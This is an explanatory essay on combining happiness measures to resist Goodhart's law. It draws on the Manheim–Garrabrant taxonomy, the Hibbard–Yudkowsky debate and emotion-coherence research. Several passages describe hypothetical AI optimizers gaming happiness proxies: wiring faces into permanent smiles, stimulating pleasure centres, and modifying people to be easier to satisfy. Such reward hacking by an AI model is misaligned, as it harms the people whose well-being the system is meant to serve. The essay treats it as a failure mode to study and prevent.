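# Combining several happiness measures so that optimizing them stays safe

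## Happiness measures and the four ways optimizing them can fail

A happiness measure is an observable quantity, or proxy, that stands in for how happy a person is. Nobody can observe another person's happiness directly, so people who study it use proxies such as survey answers, smiles, sweat on the skin or blood flow in the brain. Psychologists use proxies to compare groups of people or to follow one person over time, and an imperfect proxy is often good enough for these purposes. Governments, employers and software companies also use proxies as targets that people try to increase.

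An employer who wants happier staff might track the average score on a yearly survey. Improving the work can raise the score, but so can moving the survey to the afternoon before a holiday. A person, institution or machine that chooses actions in order to raise a score is an optimizer, and the harder it searches for ways to raise the score, the greater the optimization pressure. An obvious precaution is to combine several proxies for happiness into a composite, meaning one score or decision rule that draws on all of them. Moving the survey may raise its score without changing anyone's sleep or sick leave, so a composite that includes those measures can be harder to inflate this way. How much protection a composite gives depends on what each proxy measures and how proxies fail under pressure.

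### What the measures pick up

Self-report measures are based on people's answers to questions about their lives or feelings. For the Cantril ladder, which the American psychologist Hadley Cantril devised in the 1960s, respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10. The top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and they name the step they stand on now. The answer should reflect their own judgement of their life as a whole. Other questions are about feelings, such as how much of yesterday the respondent spent worried or smiling. A person can score high on one kind of question and low on the other.

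Measures of behaviour and expression rely on watching people. People show emotions, thoughts and desires through their faces, tone of voice and gestures, and el Kaliouby and Robinson note in *Mind-reading machines* that they do so even when dealing with a machine. The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, is a standard tool for measuring facial expressions. A trained coder uses it to break an expression down into numbered muscle movements. Researchers commonly treat a smile that lifts both the cheeks and the corners of the mouth as a sign of real enjoyment, and one that moves only the mouth as possibly polite. These measures also include people's choices, such as what they buy, how long they stay and whether they come back.

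People have little or no voluntary control over the organs that produce bodily signals. To measure skin conductance, a researcher passes a tiny current between two electrodes on the fingers, and the current rises as the sweat glands become active. Skin conductance tracks arousal, or how stirred up a person is, but not whether the feeling is pleasant. Fright and delight can produce much the same reading, so a researcher who wants to infer happiness from it needs another measure to tell them apart.

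Brain signals may measure happiness more directly than self-reports do. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby nerve cells. Researchers who study pleasure and reward often look at the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards and to cues that signal them. An fMRI measurement doesn't depend on how people describe their feelings, but blood oxygen is only a proxy for nerve activity, and nerve activity in one region is a proxy for how the person feels.

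These signals agree only in part, partly because they measure different things. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separate wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the enjoyment of it. They removed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from the reward regions of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they showed the same facial reactions of pleasure as healthy rats when given a drop of sugar solution. Conversely, people can crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure. *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, lists milder cases in which people's own choices leave them less happy, such as putting off important work, or overeating and drinking to escape their problems. Behaviour therefore mostly shows wanting. Someone who opens an app forty times a day wants to open it, but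 may not enjoy it. Reports should show liking, though memory and politeness distort them. This is a problem for anyone building a composite, because clicks, purchases and hours of use may agree closely with one another because they all track the same craving.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The tendency of proxies to fail under pressure is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment theorist, later argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them more formally. It uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal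 and its proxy to collapse.

In their set-up, a regulator, which can be anyone who steers a system, has a true goal *G* that it cannot see and a metric *M* that it can. The regulator picks a threshold *c* and keeps only the states of the world in which *M* is at least *c*, so a higher *c* means more optimization pressure.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, *M* = *G* + noise, and a regulator who selects for high *M* selects for the noise too. Suppose a city tries out a hundred programmes for lonely residents and ranks them by the average gain on the Cantril ladder. Some of each gain is real and some is luck, such as a sunny week or a cheerful interviewer. If both parts follow a normal distribution, a programme that scores *m* above the average programme has an expected true advantage of

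*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(noise)).

When luck varies across programmes as much as real effects do, the fraction is one half, and a winner that looks one step better is probably half a step better. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this effect is unavoidable, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which restates the same four variants, calls it the easiest to beat, with the advice to "just use Bayes". Both are right about different things. The formula above is the Bayesian correction, and the city can use it to estimate how good the winner is, but not to find the programme that was truly best. If every programme's score is equally noisy, the correction does not change the ranking.

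Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between a measure and well-being no longer holds. In one form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the original rule was only approximately right. Suppose well-being depends on daily hours of company *h* as *h* − 0.05*h*², and researchers have only seen people with between zero and three hours. Over that range, a straight line with slope 0.85 fits almost perfectly. An optimizer who trusts the line will fill all sixteen waking hours with company and expect a score of 13.6. The true score is 3.2, below the peak of 5 at ten hours. The other form, a change in regime, can happen even if the original rule had no error. Among ordinary people, those who laugh more are on the whole happier. But someone who searches a large population for the very highest rate of laughter will find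 patients with pseudobulbar affect, a neurological condition that causes fits of laughing or crying that don't match what the person feels. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as especially frightening because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes, rather than choosing among existing states, and the intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. If the employer with the yearly survey moves it to a holiday afternoon or edits the results, only the metric changes, which is metric manipulation. Handing out cake at the door acts on an intermediary. A good working life improves people's mood, which raises their answers, but cake changes the mood directly, so the answers no longer reflect working life. Sending everyone home early to sleep acts on a shared cause, because sleep improves both how people feel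 and how they answer. This may do real good, but once everybody sleeps well, the remaining differences in the survey reflect other things, and the survey becomes a worse guide to further decisions. Manheim and Garrabrant add that a regulator who knows the relationships perfectly can still break them by acting.

The adversarial variant needs a second agent with its own goal. In the familiar form, that agent responds to an incentive. For example, if a district pays head teachers by their pupils' reported happiness, some may suggest that miserable pupils stay at home on survey day. Economists call this a cobra effect, after a story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a form in which nobody offers an incentive. The regulator's metric is the goal plus some irrelevant factor *X*, and the other agent, knowing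 this, screens the options beforehand so that those with a high *X* also suit the agent. For instance, a new wellness app usually lifts people's answers for a week because it is new. A vendor who knows that the city will pick whichever app scores best in a one-week trial submits only products in which novelty and profit go together. The city then unintentionally selects for novelty, and so for the vendor's profit.

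### Whether the four are well drawn

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes three complaints about Garrabrant's original version of this division. One is that three variants have statistical definitions while the adversarial one depends on agents, though the writer later withdraws this complaint. Goodhart's law may have too many aspects for a single formalism to capture.

The critic still argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart. Suppose that average basketball skill rises with height across the whole range, and that a coach picks players by height alone. The coach will miss the best player. But height was an imperfect guide before the coach used it, and it is no worse a guide among the tallest players, so neither Goodhart's sentence nor the popular version ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") fits this case. The critic would keep the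 name for failures beyond the error that anyone should expect from an imperfect correlation, with one exception. People underestimate how far two highly correlated quantities separate at the extremes, so the name might fairly cover their surprise.

The critic has a point about the history, since Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. It would still be a mistake for someone who combines happiness measures to drop the category, because every measure has noise, and the consequences depend on how that noise is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, instead divide the law into a weak form, where over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal, and a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy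 between goal and metric, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose that no programme has a real effect of more than one ladder step, and that one report in a thousand contains a typing error that adds five steps. A city that compares ten programmes will almost always choose on merit, but one that compares ten thousand will choose a programme whose report contains a typing error.

The other unresolved complaint is that "adversarial" covers too much. The critic tries to split the category by the ways someone can mis-specify the incentives of an agent they delegate to. The incentive may reward the wrong outcome most. It may reward the right outcome most but penalize some steps toward it, like a tax rule that leaves people with less money after a small raise. Or the agent may control the reporting and find it easier to deceive than to deliver. Manheim, replying under the post, agreed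 that the adversarial case was the least clear of the four and needed more work. He also argued that every failure with several agents is one of the single-agent failures, triggered by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, the adversarial variant is mainly a reason to expect someone to seek out the other three, rather than a fourth way for the link between measure and goal to break. This fits the head teachers, who raise the metric by influencing who answers, and the vendor, who exploits noise.

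### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

The argument about happiness measures and very powerful optimizers predates the taxonomy and began with a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubted that laws like Isaac Asimov's could restrain a machine much more intelligent than people, since laws are ambiguous and such a machine would find the loopholes. He wanted to give the machine emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, to reward or punish their behaviour. He suggested adding predictions of future happiness, and measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He also warned against reducing the machine's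 values to one number such as average happiness, which a machine could raise by letting unhappy people die. That warning is about combining happiness across people, and the column gives no rule for combining different signals of happiness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in May 2003 to the proposal to measure happiness by faces, voices and body language together. Hibbard (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, preserves the mailing-list exchange. Yudkowsky wrote that a bliss drug would satisfy all these measures, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the system would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that only a crude stimulus-response device would behave like this, because an intelligent machine would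 build a model of the world that connected happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that nothing in his own model of the world led him to want to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

The version that became famous is narrower. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted the column and asked whether a neural network would class a tiny picture of a smiley-face with a smiling human face, and whether the galaxy would end up covered with such pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that Yudkowsky had tied the proposal to an unrelated failure of an army's neural network, had assumed a poor implementation, and had ignored a 2004 revision in which the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like, with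 people's agreement as the reward. On the second point, he argued that any recogniser good enough for a superintelligence would beat human accuracy on "human facial expressions, human voices and human body language". In a public statement, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the chapter contradicted itself because it described a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

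Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that the problem belonged to supervised learning in general, meaning learning from examples that people have labelled, and that the army network was an example. In that story, which Yudkowsky has since said he could never trace to a source, the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. His next message, Yudkowsky (2006), gives the stronger answer to the charge of contradiction. A machine can easily learn to tell two things apart, but the pictures don't show which distinction a person wants. Training examples that label smiles positive and dogs, cats and boats negative fit both a rule that excludes molecular smileys and one that includes them. More intelligence does not determine which rule the machine learns. Under the 2004 revision, a machine that takes human agreement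 as its reward might fill space with tiny loudspeakers chirping approval.

Hibbard was right to complain that the smiley example misstated his proposal. He had proposed three signals and several further measures, and a picture has no voice or posture. A machine that required all three signals to agree would reject the picture, but if the machine merely added them up, enough smiles could outweigh the missing voice and posture. The complaint doesn't hold for the mannequins, which Yudkowsky designed to show every signal on the list and had put forward three years before the draft. Hibbard's own defence relied on how accurately the machine would read the signals, not on how many there were.

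Yudkowsky returned to the subject after the book came out. In *Magical Categories*, he quotes all three signals and again argues from smiles alone, but he also describes a failure that could occur even if the machine learned exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is strong, it can wire a person's face into a permanent smile. In the taxonomy, the smileys and the mannequins are extremal failures because they lie far outside the training examples, and the wired face is a causal failure because the machine changes the metric without acting on the person's happiness.

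Robin Lee Powell, another participant in the 2006 discussion, made the causal point without mentioning faces, arguing that a machine meant to make people happy would find their pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied on the same list that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell answered that the machine could then latch on to the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard replied that most people would not call that satisfaction. They recognize satisfaction in people who are active, loved and busy with meaningful work, and he expected the machine to recognize it the same way. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded much the same point, writing that his real mistake was to overlook that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley argument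 moot after that.

Researchers have since built modest versions of what Hibbard described. *Happiness* describes models that learned from human ratings to score video clips and written scenarios by how pleasant people would find them. One of them gives −4.6 to pulling the lever in a trolley problem, so that a train hits one person instead of three, and −7.9 to leaving it alone. The textbook raises the same worry as Powell, that a powerful system might stimulate people's reward circuits directly. It also describes a gentler use, in which a system pursues some other aim and is penalized whenever an action's predicted well-being falls below a threshold. This puts much less pressure on the well-being score than maximizing it without limit. But the score still comes from a single source, people's ratings of scenes.

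Manheim and Garrabrant worked out their four variants for one metric. They mention the case of several metrics only in a footnote, where they write that it "follows similar dynamics" without deriving this. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued over a list of signals but did not settle what its length contributed. Anyone who wants to rely on a composite needs to know which of the four failures adding more measures prevents, and neither pair answered that question.

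## Choosing the measures and checking how far they agree

Adding a second measure protects a composite only if it provides evidence about happiness that the first one lacks. Two measures can agree perfectly because they share the same error, like two clocks set by the same faulty radio signal. Anyone combining measures therefore needs to know how closely they agree, and why. Emotion researchers study this agreement as coherence, the degree to which the signs of an emotion (what people report, how they behave, and how their bodies respond) rise and fall together. Their findings vary a good deal with the methods they use.

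### Between people or within one person

Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two quantities rise together exactly, 0 when a rise in one goes with no particular change in the other, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose three people watch a film with three scenes. After each scene, each person rates their amusement from 0 to 10, and an observer rates the strength of their smile on the same scale.

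| | Scene 1 (amusement / smile) | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 / 1 | 8 / 2 | 9 / 3 |
| Ben | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
| Cara | 1 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 3 / 9 |

Each of the three people smiles more when they feel more amused, so the correlation within each person is 1. Across the three people, in any scene, it is −1, because the person with the highest rating smiles least. Ann may have a still face and a habit of giving high ratings, while Cara smiles easily and rates cautiously. The correlation for the same nine pairs of numbers therefore depends on whether the researcher compares scenes for one person or people for one scene.

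Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, recommend comparing measures within each person. Differences between people, like those between Ann and Cara, can hide a real link between measures. Comparisons between people also rely on a single moment or an average over a longer period, so they miss changes from minute to minute. Most theories of emotion are about what happens inside a person when an emotion begins, compared with that person's calmer moments. In studies that compared people with each other, the correlation between reported feeling and behaviour ranged from small and negative to large and positive, and the link between reported feeling and bodily response was usually weak or absent.

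A builder can't simply adopt the researchers' preference, though, because the right comparison depends on what the composite is for. A phone service that tracks whether a change in routine helped one person needs measures that agree within that person. A city that ranks its neighbourhoods needs measures that agree between people, even if they already agree perfectly within each resident. Ranking by smiles, for example, would put Cara's neighbourhood above Ann's.

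### Time lags and agreement by coincidence

Facial expressions change faster than blood pressure. A skin conductance response peaks four to six seconds after the event, and the stress hormone cortisol takes at least about five minutes to show up in saliva. A researcher who matches a report with the bodily reading from the same second can therefore miss a real link between them.

The usual remedy is a cross-correlation. The researcher slides one series of readings along the other and computes the correlation at each shift *k*:

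*r*(*k*) = correlation of *x* at time *t* with *y* at time *t* + *k*.

If *x* is the viewer's rating and *y* is skin conductance, *r*(5) is the correlation between the ratings and skin conductance five seconds later. Mauss and colleagues recommend taking one reading a second, shifting one series by up to ten seconds in either direction, and using the highest correlation as the index of coherence.

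Taking the highest value across 21 shifts inflates the apparent agreement, because even two unrelated signals will correlate fairly well at one of them. The result therefore needs a baseline, and the review describes a strict one that pairs one viewer's ratings with a different viewer's smiles. These often correlate too, because the jokes come at the same moments for both viewers. The review's example is a cross-correlation of 0.22, a medium-sized effect by common rules of thumb. If the mismatched pairs averaged 0.20, almost all of that agreement would come from the film and very little from a link between a viewer's own feelings and face. Without the baseline, a builder might conclude that smiles track the viewer's mood when they mostly reflect the script.

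### Reports, faces and bodies

Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005), in *The tie that binds*, followed people second by second while they watched a film that made them amused and sad. Viewers turned a dial to show how strongly they felt an emotion, coders continuously rated their facial expressions, and sensors recorded their bodily responses. Within each person, reports and facial behaviour agreed closely, but bodily responses agreed only modestly with either. Agreement between face and body rose with the intensity of amusement but not of sadness. To check whether turning the dial disturbed the emotion itself, the team compared dial users with viewers who had no dial, and found little or no difference in their facial behaviour and bodily responses.

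Those conditions were close to ideal, because the stimulus was strong and varied over time, and measurement was continuous. In other studies, facial expressions have matched feelings less closely. In a study of 31 people that Mauss and colleagues cite as a warning, feelings of joy correlated at only 0.24 with smiles and 0.14 with laughter. They point out that people also laugh from embarrassment, or from relief when something bad is over, so laughter may have been a poor sign of joy. The psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies of six emotions, including happiness, and reported in 2021 an average correlation of about 0.3 between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed the expected expression. At 0.3, facial expression accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in reports.

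The average also hides the fact that contentment, unlike amusement, has no obvious facial expression. A composite that relies on faces will therefore detect amusement more easily than contentment, and an optimizer will tend to raise it by amusing people, for example with jokes.

Software that reads faces has this problem and others. In *The Thrill of Speedy Descents*, Hetland, Kjelstrup and colleagues (2019) fitted 24 downhill mountain bikers with helmet cameras that filmed their faces. A program scored 25 frames a second for happiness, sadness and four other emotions. The riders' faces showed less happiness during the descent than before or after it, and the scores were not significantly associated with the feelings that the riders reported at the end. Hetland and colleagues explain this by separating pleasure, which people feel when they reach a goal, from interest, which keeps them working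 towards a difficult one.

An odd result in their earlier study of backcountry skiers gives their explanation some support. The program found sadness to be the second most common emotion on the skiers' faces, though the skiers reported very little of it. Sad and interested faces both have raised inner brows and a lowered forehead, and differ only in the mouth. A composite that included the program's sadness score would therefore lower the scores of people who were concentrating on something they love. The lack of a correlation between faces and reports is weaker evidence. With 24 riders, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant on the usual test, so one as strong as Durán and Fernández-Dols's average could easily have gone unnoticed. The riders also gave their reports after the run, when they were judging the whole of it.

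Agreement between measures also seems to vary with age. Sato and Saito (2024), in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*, found only three studies that compared older with younger adults. In one, older people watching film clips frowned less reliably when they felt something unpleasant. In another, volunteers ate flavoured gels, and the older ones' chewing-muscle activity followed their enjoyment less closely. The third, which used sad films, found no age difference, but its viewers rated how emotionally aroused they felt instead of how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was. Earlier work on young adults had tied facial movement to pleasantness and not to arousal, so that study may have compared facial movement with the wrong rating. Sato and Saito speculate that a looser link between face and feeling helps older people cope. Whatever the cause,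 a formula fitted to young adults may misjudge how older people feel.

### Bodily signals among themselves

Michalska and Díaz (2025) report in *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* that even bodily signals usually correlate only modestly with one another, so combining several may not make up for the weakness of each. Two branches of the nervous system control the inner organs. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and the parasympathetic branch calms it. Heart rate depends on both, while skin conductance depends on the sympathetic branch alone. In stress experiments, certain drugs block the rise in heart rate but leave the skin response intact. Either branch can act without the other, so a rising heart rate may mean more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both. The anatomy therefore doesn't support treating the two signals as interchangeable.

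The combined pattern of bodily signals does not reliably identify an emotion either. Researchers pooled 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions in adults without a clinical diagnosis, and found that bodily responses varied a great deal within each emotion. In *Variation is the norm*, an endnote to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett writes that four meta-analyses covering hundreds of experiments found no consistent bodily "fingerprint" for any emotion.

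Bodily signals can still be useful. Laulan, Millet and Rimmele (2026) note in *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* that earlier laboratory studies of young adults found small to moderate correlations between reported feelings and signals such as heart rate and skin conductance. The correlations shrink when people suppress an emotion but not when they accept it. Skin conductance tracks arousal, not pleasure, so it can at best suggest that a feeling is strong after a smile or a report has suggested that it is pleasant.

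### The dual-process account

People may have two partly independent emotion systems, which would explain why facial expressions agree with self-reports more closely than bodily responses do. On this account, an automatic system is fast and mostly unconscious and shows in bodily responses. A reflective system is slower and more deliberate and shows in what people say and, at least in part, in how they behave. Measures of the same system should agree with each other, and measures of different systems should agree weakly or not at all. *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* (Cho, Van Doren and colleagues, 2018) sets out this account and places facial expressions between the two systems, since they have both universal and culturally learned elements. The account predicts the pattern in the 2005 film study, where dial ratings and facial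 expressions agreed closely and both agreed less with bodily responses.

If self-reports and facial expressions agree because people deliberately control both, then some of their agreement reflects that control. A waiter who has learned to smile at customers has also learned to say that he is fine, so a composite that treats his face and his words as independent evidence of happiness counts the same politeness twice. Averaging the measures does not remove errors they share.

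Cho and colleagues provide indirect evidence on which kind of sign goes with well-being. They re-analysed an experiment with 127 American students (52 Asian American and 75 European American) and calculated separately how closely each student's self-reported emotions, facial expressions and bodily responses matched the typical pattern of the student's cultural group. Students whose self-reports were closer to their group's pattern were less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. A match in facial expressions was unrelated to well-being. Among Asian Americans only, a match in bodily responses went with identifying more strongly with the group, but this result disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

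Life satisfaction is itself a report, and people's habits in answering questions can make two sets of answers correlate regardless of how they feel. Agreement with life satisfaction therefore doesn't by itself show that reports are the measure to trust.

### Asking someone who knows the person

Ratings by friends, partners or relatives offer a partial check on such habits, since someone else fills in the form. Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack pooled 44 samples with nearly 9,000 people and found that people's ratings of their own well-being correlated at about 0.4 with ratings by others who knew them. That is clearly better than chance but well short of agreement, as one would expect from observers who know a person well but have no direct access to their feelings.

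It also overstates how independent the two ratings are. A sister rates her brother's happiness partly from his face and habits, but also from what he tells her. If he tells everyone that his new job is wonderful, both ratings will go up. A friend's or relative's rating helps most against errors made while answering, such as those caused by a sunny day or a misread question, and least against a story the person tells consistently.

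### Brain signals

Mauss and colleagues leave brain activity out of their list of response systems because emotional responses, including bodily ones, take place in the brain or are represented there. So a brain scan is more than another outward sign like a smile or pulse, and it appeals to builders because it might measure what underlies all of these signs.

So far, the evidence linking brain signals to reported well-being comes from small samples. The neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues scanned 26 people as they chose between safe and risky bets, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were at that moment. Happiness depended less on how much people had won than on whether recent results had beaten their expectations, and activity in the striatum, the reward region described earlier, followed the same pattern. The team then confirmed the finding about happiness in more than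 18,000 people who played the game on their phones. The phone study did not include brain scans, so the finding about the striatum still rests on 26 people.

The psychologist Heather Urry and colleagues studied steadier differences between people. They recorded resting brain waves from 84 adults in their late fifties with scalp electrodes, and found that those with more activity on the left side of the frontal lobes than on the right reported higher well-being. Researchers associate that asymmetry with a readiness to approach things and pursue goals. Both signals are therefore closely tied to the brain systems for reward and pursuit, which section one described as the source of wanting. Someone who adds a brain measure to a composite because it seems more direct than a questionnaire may end up measuring wanting instead of happiness.

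### Competing readings of weak agreement

The plainest explanation for weak agreement is poor instruments. Random error in two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero, and by an amount that anyone can calculate. Let the reliability of a measure be the share of its variation that is not random error. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*).

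If happiness reports and smile ratings had a true correlation of 0.8, but reliabilities of only 0.5 and 0.6, researchers would see a correlation of about 0.44. They can also use the formula in reverse, to test whether noise explains a low correlation. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8 and the observed correlation is 0.2, the true correlation is 0.25, so noise explains very little of the disagreement. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which isn't true of the waiter's smile and his answer.

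Weak studies, like weak instruments, reduce the agreement between measures. If a film barely moves its audience, nobody's feelings change enough for the signs to vary together. Researchers also get less agreement when they ask for a single rating after the film, because people misremember. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, add that earlier experiments, which found little evidence of coherence, mostly compared one signal with one report at a time, or analysed signals and reports separately. If these problems fully explained the low agreement, better equipment and statistics would gradually bring the measures into line.

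That probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since reports and bodily responses agreed only modestly in the 2005 study even with a strong film and readings every second. Another possibility is that the instruments work well enough but measure different things. A rider's face shows her interest during the run and her report gives her judgment afterwards, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Culture and manners also change some signs but not others. For example, someone may hide amusement at a funeral and still feel it. According to *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire*, there is also substantial evidence that bodily arousal and felt arousal often fail to match. If the instruments do measure different things, better equipment won't make them agree, and a builder has to decide which of those things belong in the composite.

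Barrett's theory of constructed emotion goes further. It holds that happiness is a category people apply to many different states, and that no single mechanism inside the person produces a fixed set of signs for it. One happy person may be laughing and another half asleep. The psychologist James Coan illustrates the general idea with a bear. Someone who meets a charging bear runs, and their heart races because running requires it. Someone who sees a bear at the zoo may also call the feeling fear, though their heart rate barely changes and they feel no urge to run, because they don't need to. The rival view, that a central fear mechanism switches on all the signs together, predicts that the signs should agree more closely as the emotion gets stronger.

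The experiments do not settle this dispute, partly because both sides can accommodate a range of results. Mauss and colleagues argue that, with their usual qualifications, theorists on both sides expect some agreement that varies with the signs, the person and the setting. Defenders of a central mechanism accept that people suppress expressions. Their opponents accept that similar situations tend to produce similar responses, so signs may occur together without a common cause inside the person. Coherence that strengthens with intensity should favour the central mechanism, but the 2005 study found this for amusement and not for sadness.

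A planned experiment may show whether the quality of the body's signals affects how closely feelings and bodily responses agree. Laulan and colleagues will compare 40 young adults breathing normal air, 40 young adults breathing air with about 12 per cent oxygen, as at an altitude of 4,000 metres, and 40 older adults breathing normal air. All will rate emotional pictures while sensors record their heart rate and skin conductance. The researchers predict that low oxygen and age both weaken the link between feelings and bodily responses by making the signals that reach the brain less dependable. With groups this small, the experiment can reliably detect only medium to large differences, so a null result would not rule out a smaller effect.

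A builder can test which explanation fits the measures at hand before theorists settle the question. Repeating each measure on the same people under the same conditions gives its reliability, which the builder can use in the formula above to find how much of the disagreement is noise. To check whether facial and bodily signs keep their meaning across settings, the builder can fit a rule that predicts reports from those signs in one setting, such as watching films, and test it in another, such as family dinners. If the rule works when fitted to each person in each setting but fails in other settings, as constructed-emotion theorists would expect, the builder should calibrate separately for each setting or drop the measure. If it fails in every setting even though the measures are reliable, the signs probably reflect something other than what people report.

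### When disagreement is the useful part

Addiction is the clearest case of measures that disagree but are all correct. Robinson and Berridge, whose distinction between wanting and liking the previous section described, explain it with their theory of incentive sensitization. Repeated use of a drug makes the brain's dopamine system increasingly sensitive to the drug and to things that signal it, such as a lighter or a certain street corner, so these signals set off stronger urges. The systems that produce enjoyment do not become more sensitive in the same way, and tolerance may even reduce the pleasure of each dose. Wanting therefore increases while liking stays the same or falls, and the signals can bring back the urge long after the person has stopped using the drug.

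A composite that tracks a smoker through this process might record that he buys more cigarettes, smokes the first one earlier in the day, responds more strongly in the scanner to a picture of a packet, and says he enjoys smoking less than he used to. The first three measures rise and the fourth falls. Treating the disagreement as noise and siding with the majority would count one craving three times and override the only measure of enjoyment. The disagreement shows that he now craves cigarettes more but enjoys them less.

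The same pattern can arise without a drug, as with the app that people keep opening but may not enjoy. It helps to ask people separately whether they want something and whether they like it, since the answers can differ. It also helps to sort candidate measures by whether they track seeking or enjoyment before looking at correlations. Otherwise, the correlations will favour whichever group has more measures, which for most companies will be the seeking group because clicks are easy to collect.

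Other kinds of disagreement may be informative in the same way. Michalska and Díaz argue that clinicians should pay attention to the direction of disagreement between report and body in children and adolescents. A child who reports little feeling while the body responds normally may be unaware of the emotion, while another child may report strong feelings with the same normal bodily response. Averaging report and body would blur the two cases. Michalska and Díaz have mixed evidence for this idea and present it as a model to test. Mauss, Shallcross and colleagues (2011) argue in *Don't Hide Your Happiness!* that a smile that doesn't match what the person feels may get in the way of connecting with others, but a composite that simply added up smiles would count it as a gain.

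### The builder's dilemma

Suppose a builder already has self-reports and is considering adding another measure. If the new measure correlates with them at 0.95, the reports already account for about 90 per cent of its variation, so it adds little information. If it is another question on the same form, whatever distorts the first answer will probably distort the second too. If the new measure correlates with the reports at only 0.1, they account for 1 per cent of its variation. It might capture a side of happiness that people can't put into words, but it might just as easily capture something unrelated to happiness.

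Choosing a measure in between, like a friend's rating at 0.4, is sensible but doesn't resolve the difficulty, because a correlation of 0.4 can arise in several ways. Two measures may each track happiness with a lot of separate noise, track different parts of it, or have nothing in common except the person's wish to make a good impression. Builders can guess which from what they know about how each measure works, and they can prefer measures that would fail for different reasons. But the reports they check everything against are only a proxy for happiness. When a measure disagrees with the reports, either could be wrong, and the correlation doesn't show which.

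## Averaging the measures

A builder who can't tell which of two measures is wrong can average them. This is the natural answer to regressional Goodhart, in which an optimizer who picks the highest score is partly selecting for luck. A cheerful interviewer may raise a programme's score on the Cantril ladder, but she doesn't affect friends' ratings or sick leave. If the errors in the measures are unrelated, they partly cancel in the average, while the programme's real effect remains.

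### How much error averaging removes

Ladder steps and days of sick leave have different units, so the builder first puts every measure on a common scale. The usual way is to subtract the measure's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which is its typical spread. A simple model then treats each programme's score on each measure as

score = true value + error.

Suppose there are *J* measures, each with an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two measures. The average score equals the true value plus the average of the *J* errors. To find the variance of that average, the builder first adds up the errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of the *J* variances, *J*σ², plus a term ρσ² for each of the *J*(*J* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by *J* divides its variance by *J*², which gives

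var(average error) = σ² × (1/*J* + ((*J* − 1)/*J*) × ρ).

As the builder adds measures, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ², the shared error, which averaging cannot remove.

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of measures:

effective number = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ).

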